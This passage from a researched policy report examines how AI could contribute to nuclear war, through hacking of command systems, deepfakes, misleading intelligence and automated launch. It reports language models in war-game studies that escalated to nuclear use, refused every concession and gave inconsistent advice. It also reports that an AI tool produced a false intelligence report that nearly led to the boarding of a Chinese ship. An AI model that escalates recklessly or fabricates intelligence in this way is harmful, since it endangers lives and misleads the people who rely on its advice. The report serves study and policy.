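These results are good evidence against the idea that a cabinet will use nuclear weapons as soon as it hears that its command system is weak, but they cannot rule out a small chance of it. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 29 teams, so the 21 per cent figure represents about six teams. If the true rate of nuclear use among vulnerable teams were 10 per cent, which would be alarming in a real crisis, a group of 29 would still record none about one time in twenty.

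The game also left out some of the conditions that matter most. Players had about three hours for both scenarios, with no live opponent and no missiles on a screen. They read on their cards that a weakness existed and that an attack would cut off their ability to launch, so they did not have to interpret an unexplained fault and had little reason to think that launching was still an option. Real leaders would more likely lose contact with part of the force and be unsure about the rest, which is the situation where "use it or lose it" reasoning makes sense.

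The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran another set of games with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security, and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This counts against the idea that merely hearing about an enemy's AI will make officials rush, but the games did not test what officials would do during an attack.

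### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to war

States hack each other constantly and almost never respond with force. Schneider summarises research on large sets of cyber incidents, hacking during conventional wars, and war games and surveys. None of it links cyber operations to more violent crises, and in some cases these operations seem to have eased tensions by giving a government an alternative to military force.

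Kreps and Schneider concluded from survey experiments that cyberattacks may not stir the same emotions as more overt uses of force. Other scholars argue that most attacks do only limited and temporary damage, or that cyber weapons are hard to build and maintain, which makes them poorly suited to coercion. However, in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, Buchanan (2017) disputed Joshua Rovner's claim that states use cyber weapons publicly and see little blowback.

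The record is strong evidence about attacks on companies, ministries and power grids, but there are reasons to doubt that it applies to NC3. It contains no publicly confirmed attack on a nuclear command system, so it cannot show how a government would react to one. States may also have avoided the most provocative targets, in which case their caution partly explains the absence of escalation.

Even a temporary disruption of nuclear command could be dangerous, because a nuclear force disabled for an hour may be unable to act when it is needed, whereas a bank can reopen the next week. When Acton wrote in 2020, official US policy explicitly raised the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems.

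Most recorded attacks also took place in peacetime or between states that were not close to nuclear war. People in charge of warning systems have so far treated alarms with caution, as Schneider notes and the false alarms of the Cold War show. Whether they would be as cautious during a war depends largely on what they already believed when the alarm came.

### The same fault in peace and in crisis

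Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a fault should change someone's mind. It combines the prior, which is the probability of an attack before the fault appeared, with how likely the fault would be with and without an attack:

P(attack given fault) = P(fault given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(fault)

P(fault) is the total chance of a fault from any cause. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that a communications link fails with probability 0.8 if someone is attacking it and 0.01 if nobody is. On a quiet day, officials put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000. The link then fails:

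0.8 × 0.001 ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.07

The chance of an attack is 7 per cent, so the officials should call a technician. If the link instead fails during a severe crisis, when they already put the chance of an attack at 1 in 20, the same calculation gives an 81 per cent chance of an attack.

If the equipment is less reliable and fails innocently with probability 0.05, a failure is weaker evidence.

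| Chance of an attack before the fault | Innocent failure rate | Chance of an attack after the fault | Chance of seeing a fault at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 7% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.01 | 81% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.05 | 46% | 8.8% |

Unreliable equipment is still dangerous because it makes alarms more frequent. On the quiet day, officials would see faults nearly five times as often, and they could misjudge any of them.

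Moving from the quiet day to the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 53, while the fivefold change in reliability changes them only fivefold. An official who judges the outage a probable attack during the crisis may therefore be reasoning soundly, even though the same data justified calling a technician a month earlier. Anything that raises the prior probability of an attack has this effect, including news that a rival has an AI that can break into almost any software.

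Officials would make the result worse if they counted related faults as separate evidence or confused an attack on communications with a nuclear attack. A second failure on the quiet day would raise the estimated chance of an attack on communications from 7 to about 86 per cent if the two links were independent, but it would add nothing if both ran through one broken switch. Even if that chance were 81 per cent, officials would still have to estimate how often an enemy that jams a link goes on to fire nuclear missiles, which may be rare in a conventional war.

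### How smaller wars could create the crisis

If the risk depends so much on whether a crisis is already under way, an estimate of it needs to include how often such crises arise. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) model one way they can start, when civil wars, proxy wars or wars involving smaller states draw in the great powers. Sixty-one conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

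Their first model follows a single war step by step:

Risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

Involvement means great powers back opposing sides. Escalation means their involvement creates pressure towards a direct clash, and de-escalation is the share of those cases that they defuse. It is better to read the result as a number of great-power wars per year, because the formula multiplies by how often smaller wars occur. The paper labels it as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller war.

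Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula. For illustration, suppose that ten new wars start each year, a tenth of them draw great powers onto opposing sides, a tenth of those create serious pressure to escalate, and the great powers defuse 95 per cent of that last group. That gives 0.005 great-power wars a year, or one every 200 years. When de-escalation nearly always works, a small decline in it matters a great deal. If the great powers defused only 90 per cent, the risk would double.

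Kempkey and colleagues also explain the Cold War this way. It produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers, which they attribute to successful management of a persistently high risk. Governments had channels of communication, hours to decide, and some distance from the forces they sponsored. As evidence of the risk, they cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defend an ally. In 41 per cent of these cases, the adversary escalated despite the commitment.

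That reading is plausible, but a record of zero fits a low rate of escalation equally well. The formula multiplies the two rates, so neither can be estimated from the outcome alone. The paper also acknowledges that the terms may not be independent. A great power that becomes more involved may take more care to keep its role deniable, which would make escalation less likely.

They expect AI to make involvement easier, shorten the time for decisions and spread false information during crises, though it could also improve early warning and communication between rivals. They judge it "somewhat likely" that this route will become more dangerous. They use such phrases to describe how likely a change in a given direction is, not how large it would be, and accept that the increase may be small.

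A second model covers wars that never escalate directly but leave the great powers more hostile to each other:

Risk of great-power war = instability effect × baseline rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

The instability effect is a multiplier, so a value of 1 means that smaller wars do not change the risk, and 1.2 means that they raise it by a fifth. Smaller wars can raise the risk, for example, by breaking alliances, weakening norms or being used to test AI weapons, which can speed up an arms race. Before adding the two results together, a modeller has to check that the baseline does not already include the wars in the first model.

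Both formulas end with war between great powers, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for nuclear use. Such a war could stay conventional. Kempkey and colleagues treat a conflict between India and Pakistan as a smaller one that might draw in the United States and China, so a nuclear war confined to India and Pakistan would not count as an outcome in either model.

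## Social crisis, false information and deceived leaders

An attacker can mislead a government without breaking into its warning network, because false information can also reach leaders through a phone call, a news site or an aide's briefing. Disorder at home can also change the risks leaders will take abroad. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* raises the concern that poorly informed leaders will launch weapons they would not have launched if they had fully understood events.

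Social crisis and false information could contribute to nuclear war in three ways. Fabricated evidence could deceive a leader or an adviser. Public anger and confusion could narrow a leader's choices during a confrontation. Years of disorder could make confrontations more frequent and weaken the institutions that usually end them. Each of these needs its own evidence, since fabricated material that deceives the public may not deceive a general.

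### Fabricated evidence in front of a leader

Deepfakes are convincing fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. Erin Dumbacher's *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) argues that a deepfake could persuade the leader of a nuclear state that an enemy's first strike was under way. An AI tool that analyses intelligence could also raise a false alarm about an enemy mobilisation. US policy requires a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this gives little protection if that person believes a deepfake.

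Presidents also see material that no intelligence officer has checked. Dumbacher notes that President Trump and many of his close advisers view deepfakes on their phones and sometimes repost them, and warns that fooling a president for even a few minutes could be catastrophic. The article recommends that people keep control of early warning for as long as AI systems can invent facts or be misled by faked inputs.

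AI makes fakes cheaper, quicker to produce and more lifelike, and it can imitate a voice the victim knows. A fake would lead to nuclear use only if a leader believed it, concluded that an attack was imminent, and acted before anyone checked. A fake video of a missile launch would be unlikely to succeed, because satellites and radars would show no missiles. A fake about something sensors can't detect, such as an enemy's secret decision to attack, would be harder to disprove.

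The clearest case of a fake changing military behaviour predates deepfakes. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later reported that Pakistan had put its air force on high alert. The alarm faded after American diplomats reached the real minister, who denied making the call. Voice cloning would make the same hoax easier now.

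In December 2016, a cruder fake deceived Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif. A website published an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to a man who had already left office. Asif replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the report was false, and the exchange ended there. Asif belonged to the body that decides on Pakistani nuclear use, but there is no public sign that the story changed the readiness of any weapon.

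A false claim can also raise tension even when nobody believes it. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister phoned Western counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim, and international inspectors found no sign of such work at three Ukrainian sites. Western officials still worried that Moscow was inventing an excuse to escalate. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that this campaign risked a war between Russia and NATO.

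Herbert Lin, whose work on cyber threats to nuclear command is discussed above, wrote in the same issue about hypothetical crises in which AI contaminates intelligence. By summer, something similar had happened. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

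Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an account of the CNN story, gives the details. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

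One of CNN's anonymous sources said that the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest, and any path to nuclear use would have needed several more steps. The case is still better evidence than any deepfake so far, because a false claim passed through a military bureaucracy and led to orders without anyone intending to deceive. According to Ynetnews, the US military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

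In all these cases, the chain of events stopped when someone contacted the supposed speaker or went back to the original evidence. Such checks work best when they are independent. For example, three reviewers who each miss the error in a false report 1 time in 10 will all miss it 1 time in 1,000 if they use separate evidence. That figure could be close to 1 in 10 if they all read the same AI-written summary and have nothing to compare it with.

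### Persuading a voter and deceiving an official

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from experiments on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. The system they had optimised most heavily for persuasion moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little. Training and instructing the models to persuade helped most, especially by supplying many factual claims. About 30 per cent of the most persuasive system's claims were inaccurate.

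Effects on voting choices in the United States were smaller. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The models in these experiments are now more than a year old, so today's systems may be more persuasive.

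AI can also weaken false beliefs. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

A shift of a few percentage points across millions of voters can decide an election, but a small shift in one leader's beliefs can lead to a launch only if the leader is already close to ordering one. For example, a president might be willing to order a strike only if at least 90 per cent sure of an incoming attack, and currently put the chance at 5 per cent. Even if beliefs about an attack moved as easily as political opinions, a 16-point shift would raise that estimate to only 21 per cent.

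The setting also differs. The volunteers agreed to talk to a chatbot about questions on which reasonable people disagree. Whether missiles are in the air is a question of fact, and an official has secret intelligence and specialist staff to help answer it. A foreign propagandist also has no obvious way to get a president into a ten-minute conversation. However, if secrecy rules allow only a handful of people to see a forged intercept, fewer experts will have a chance to spot the forgery.

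Officials who use chatbots at work give up some of this protection. Defense One (2026) reports research from the Wharton business school in which people using AI spent less and less time checking its answers, and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots that flatter users give them false confidence and reinforce what they already believe. Neither study tested intelligence officers handling secret material, who are trained to weigh sources. But the analyst in the Chinese ship case had that training, and the intelligence veterans who spoke to CNN thought younger colleagues were more likely to trust the tools.

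### When leaders misjudge true information

Leaders can also blunder without receiving false information. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could bring about a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up an escalation spiral, and overwhelming decision-makers with information during a crisis.

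People feel strongly about one victim but hardly more about a million, which the psychologist Slovic calls psychic numbing. A related bias, the prominence effect, leads people to decide by whichever consideration is easiest to defend. In a crisis, that would often be national security, even for someone who also cares about the civilians a strike would kill. An AI tool that ranked a president's options by military advantage could strengthen both tendencies, because the ranking would leave out most of what makes nuclear use terrible. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also warns that AI may distort both the choices people consider and the information they use.

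Deterrence theory mostly assumes that leaders will not attack if they understand that they would lose more than they would gain. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) contrasts this assumption with decades of psychological research in which emotions, mental shortcuts and small changes of context altered people's choices. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) argues that the problem is worst where one person dominates the government. Such leaders face fewer institutional limits, so their biases have more influence on state decisions. Besides the prominence effect, McDermott lists overconfidence, the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement more than its accuracy deserves) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a plan will take and what it will cost).

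These biases are well established, but nobody has measured how much AI adds to them in a nuclear crisis. They also do not all make war more likely, since an overloaded president may freeze or put off a decision, which is usually the safer mistake. In the CSIS games described earlier, what experienced officials knew about a rival's AI had no observable effect on their strategy, though this does not show how they would use their own AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* agrees with Slovic and Lin that human misjudgement is the realistic danger, arguing that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines.

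Speed is probably the most dangerous of Slovic and Lin's three effects, because advisers could correct a president's poor judgement if they had time.

### Public pressure during a confrontation

False content can also influence leaders through the public. AI can quickly produce huge quantities of fake footage of atrocities or victories, in any language. For this footage to lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, the public would have to direct its anger at a nuclear-armed rival, and the leader would have to fear that backing down would be politically ruinous. A military move made to satisfy the public would then have to provoke a larger one, and the fighting would have to keep escalating.

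The false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 was a test of what mass fear does by itself. On 13 January a state emergency worker mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones across the islands, warning of an incoming ballistic missile. People hid in bathrooms and storm drains. The governor learned within about two minutes that the alert was false, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, longer than a North Korean missile would need to reach Hawaii. The head of the state agency later resigned, and the agency began requiring two people to send an alert.

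The alert led to no known change in US nuclear forces, because military commanders had their own sensors, which showed no missile. The danger might have been greater in North Korea. If its leaders had seen Americans taking shelter, they could have wondered whether the US government was about to start a war and was preparing its people for it.

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers posted a deepfake on a Ukrainian television channel's website. It showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. The government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a video, and Zelensky rejected it in a video of his own the day it appeared. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it. The fake was clumsy, but the warning and quick reply would have helped against a better one, though a leader cut off from the media could not have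 replied so fast.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the hardest test so far, because both countries have nuclear weapons and false content spread widely. An altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. Indian television channels falsely reported that Karachi's port had been destroyed. Clips from a video game circulated as combat footage.

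India reacted by ordering the social network X to block more than 8,000 accounts. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had called Pakistan's air force the undisputed king of the skies, quoting a fake front page. But there is no public evidence that either government chose a target or ordered an attack because of false content. The two armies' operations chiefs agreed by phone on the fourth day to stop fighting.

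Fakes may hardly matter to governments in a short war. Or they may have helped end this one by letting both publics believe they had won, which made it easier for both governments to stop. Had the fighting gone on for weeks, with heavy casualties, the same belief in victory could have made the public less willing to accept a compromise. The fighting lasted four days, which is too short to show which effect is stronger.

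Public anger usually does not lead to military orders. Governments can instead calm their own supporters, exaggerate a small success or negotiate in secret. McDermott notes that public opinion constrains many leaders of newer nuclear powers less than it constrains leaders of democracies, so the same propaganda would put less pressure on them.

Public opinion cannot be relied on to stop a leader from using nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 US soldiers. Close to 60 per cent approved of the strike, even when it would kill two million civilians. A leader who wanted to use nuclear weapons might therefore find more support than expected, but this does not mean that the public would force a reluctant leader to use them.

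### Whether unrest at home causes wars abroad

Long periods of disorder could raise the risk more slowly, by making confrontations more common. AI might contribute to disorder by eliminating jobs, increasing distrust of news and officials, or enabling attacks on power and water systems. The usual argument that disorder leads to confrontation is the theory of diversionary war, which holds that a leader in trouble at home starts a conflict abroad to unite the country.

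Research gives this theory only weak support. Jack Levy's review *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989) noted that historians often cited the motive, while statistical studies found no consistent link between conflict at home and conflict abroad. Contrary to the theory, Chiozza and Goemans found in *Peace Through Insecurity* (2003) that leaders were less likely to start an international crisis when they were more likely to lose office. A weak leader may be unable to survive a defeat politically, or may need the army at home.

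Even the standard examples look doubtful. In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Taylor Fravel examined two cases that should fit the theory well, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. He found that concerns about the territory and the other side's behaviour explained both decisions better than domestic unrest did.

Civil war is a better-supported route. Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz (2008) found in *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* that a country in civil war was considerably more likely to get into a military dispute with another state. Most of these disputes grew out of the civil war itself, when neighbours backed rebels or troops chased rebels across a border. This fits the model by Kempkey and colleagues, in which smaller wars pull in great powers. But this route requires disorder far worse than riots or a collapse of trust in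 the news.

Severe disorder in nuclear states has sometimes coincided with conflict abroad and sometimes been followed by better relations. In March 1969, during the Cultural Revolution, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. Some historians think Mao wanted an outside enemy to unite the country, while others think he wanted to deter Soviet pressure. Soviet officials hinted at strikes on China's nuclear sites, and by October China's leaders had left Beijing and put their forces on alert. Talks then eased the crisis. In August 1991, coup plotters isolated the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his nuclear briefcase for about three days. The Soviet Union broke up within months, and relations with the West improved.

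These two cases suggest that the effect of disorder on the chance of war depends on whether the country has a hostile rival. China in 1969 already had a bitter dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour, whereas in the Soviet Union in 1991, leaders on all sides wanted good relations. A modeller should therefore not give every increase in unrest the same effect on the chance of war, and for many countries the best estimate of that effect may be close to zero.

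### How small disruptions might add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the broadest case for the danger of prolonged disorder in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts two ideas of how AI could destroy humanity's future. On the "decisive" view, a single event does so, typically the actions of a superintelligent machine. On the "accumulative" view, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

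In this argument, the world is a network of economic, political and military systems. A disruption starts in one place, spreads through the network and meets other disruptions on the way. Some disruptions reinforce themselves, as when surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance. As damage builds up, the network gets worse at correcting itself, until it reaches a threshold beyond which a small disruption has a very large effect.

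Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust officials or the media. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars as desperate or opportunistic governments and groups turn to force.

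Kasirzadeh responds to two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more closely connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the pandemic also supports the objection, since it disrupted nearly every country and most economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that a complicated model is more realistic, and proposes monitoring and computer simulations to find the thresholds. The paper does not include such simulations, so it describes a possible mechanism but does not estimate how close the world is to any threshold.

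The accumulative account also depends on repair being slow. If eight serious disruptions happen each year and each takes three months to fix, an average of two are in progress at any time. If AI doubles both the number of disruptions and the repair time, the average rises to eight, but if it doubles the number and halves the repair time, the average stays at two. The account therefore holds only if AI causes more disruptions without making societies better at recovering from them.

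The weakest step in the path to nuclear war is the one from disorder to fighting between states. Kasirzadeh gives it two sentences, neither of which mentions nuclear weapons. Nothing in the story explains why governments busy with blackouts and riots would attack each other, and research on diversionary war suggests that many would avoid it. The story would be stronger if the blackout hit two nuclear states that were already in a confrontation and each blamed the other. But then the confrontation and the mistaken blame would be the main causes of the war, and a single cyberattack at the wrong moment might be enough to start it without the years of decline.

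## Other routes to nuclear war, with and without AI

AI could help start a nuclear war in several ways besides hacking and social disorder. Researchers have studied sensors that find hidden weapons, automated warning or launch, AI advisers that favour escalation, and a war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. All of these routes add to a risk that existed before AI. How much attention hacking and social disorder deserve depends partly on how they compare with the others.

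### Sensors that find hidden missiles

Second-strike capability depends mainly on weapons that are hard to find. Submarines hide in the ocean, and trucks move missiles between forests, tunnels and garages. An attacker searches for them with sonar, radar and satellites, which produce far more data than people can examine. AI could pick out the faint signs of a submarine or truck and track it from one sensor to the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect AI to make it possible to find these weapons or to build a leak-proof missile defence.

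As Maas and colleagues warned, that could tempt one side to strike first. The sensors would not have to work to create danger, because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states quick to launch.

Past efforts to find submarines and mobile missiles give some reason for calm. During the Cold War, the US Navy used underwater microphones to track many Soviet submarines in the Atlantic, and no war followed. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any launchers. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but so have ways of hiding from them. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent AI's attempts to find or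 stop these weapons.

A disarming strike also has to find nearly everything at about the same time. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it destroys all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. This argument is weaker for Britain and France, which may have only one missile submarine at sea. It is also weaker if one breakthrough exposes every submarine at once, because the chances would no longer be independent. Such "transparent" oceans are still only a possible future capability, according to ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI*.

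### Automated warning and launch

Perimeter (also called Dead Hand), Russia's back-up launch system, is the best-known precedent for automated launch. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet version worked. Once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

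Requiring both conditions protects against some accidents. Hackers who cut the link to Moscow would meet only one, because the sensors would detect no explosion. But a terrorist bomb that went off during a communications failure might meet both.

Perimeter can also make a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to act on an ambiguous warning. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want a similar system for the United States. One view in ChinaTalk's discussion is that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. In a 2016 paper summarised by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), Anthony Barrett advised the United States to do what it can to make Russia less likely to activate Perimeter. He suggested, for example, that it avoid developing electromagnetic weapons that could seem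 aimed at Russian command systems.

A fully automated system would remove the officer in the bunker, who might notice that something was wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but nobody can undo a nuclear strike. A system that learned from data would have almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from. Automating only the warning carries a milder form of the same risk, because people tend to trust computers too much, and an officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm.

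Given these dangers, a government would need a strong reason to automate. One possible reason is that a threat is more believable if the leader who makes it cannot back out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this by asking people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens nuclear strikes if NATO responds with missiles or aircraft. In one version President Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack.

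| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the automated threat | Willingness to defy the automated threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher than for the ordinary threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024, with milder wording | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference; about 39% for both threats | 9 points lower |

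Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for backing down.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) warns that a system built for defence could in this way support an invasion. But the survey measures how the target of a threat would react, and the leader making the threat would still have to accept the loss of control. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would find it hard to prove that, and a rival that doubted it might defy the threat.

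### Language models as crisis advisers

AI could give officials bad advice even if they make every launch decision themselves. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But planning and intelligence also shape what a president hears in a crisis, and the US military has already used AI for both in operations in Iran.

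*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave in a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen the original action knew of the change.

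In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for use on or near a battlefield. In 76 per cent, a side went at least as far as threatening a strategic strike, which could destroy the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

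GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. But someone who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions and got less aggressive answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation in a crisis or war. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could take no further action, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear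 force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models threatened to use it in 8 to 22 per cent.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. Part of it comes from what each study counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, so if each model chose nuclear use on 2 per cent of its turns, roughly half of the games would still include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules. Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent that retaliated, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again. A real adviser would also face a continuing crisis, but would work for people who care about surviving it as well as winning.

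Neither study shows whether the models are more aggressive than people, because neither gave human players the same scenarios. In the war game by Schneider and colleagues, 9 per cent of human teams used nuclear weapons in the harsher scenario, but the rules and the story were different. A US–China war game without nuclear options offers a closer comparison. Jensen and colleagues note that models in that game could be more aggressive than national security experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly.

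The models in the benchmark also gave inconsistent advice. The five answers to an escalation question all matched only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

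The main objection to this route is that a model acting as an adviser cannot launch weapons. A leader would have to ask it for advice, get a recommendation to escalate, and follow it despite what human advisers said. Officials might come to distrust the models because their answers are inconsistent. But an official who already wanted to escalate could also keep asking until a model recommended it. The experiments are a good reason to keep today's models out of nuclear planning, but they provide little evidence of how often a leader would take such advice.

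### War to stop a rival's AI lead

Governments might also go to war over AI itself. Rendall and colleagues start from the old idea that a state may attack a rising rival while it still can. If advanced AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one, and the trailing state would have little time to act.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. It is supposed to work like nuclear deterrence, with each state holding back because it expects the others to respond. If deterrence failed and sabotage did not stop the project, rivals could next launch a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

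Some American politicians already talk about AI as a contest with a single winner. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They also write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If China is not racing, the United States has less reason to start a war.

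The nearest precedents for attacking a country over AI are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union before it built a large arsenal, and China before it tested a bomb, but presidents decided against both. Attacking a nuclear-armed state over AI would be far riskier than any of these attacks, and nobody has done anything like it.

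A government would also struggle to know when to attack. Governments can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't count AI capability that way, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing measurements as imprecise and often wrong. That uncertainty could lead a frightened government to assume the worst, but it could also persuade a cautious one to wait. Spying is a less drastic alternative, because a state that can steal its rival's models has less need to destroy them.

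### What governments have promised about human control

All of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, sets out what each government has said.

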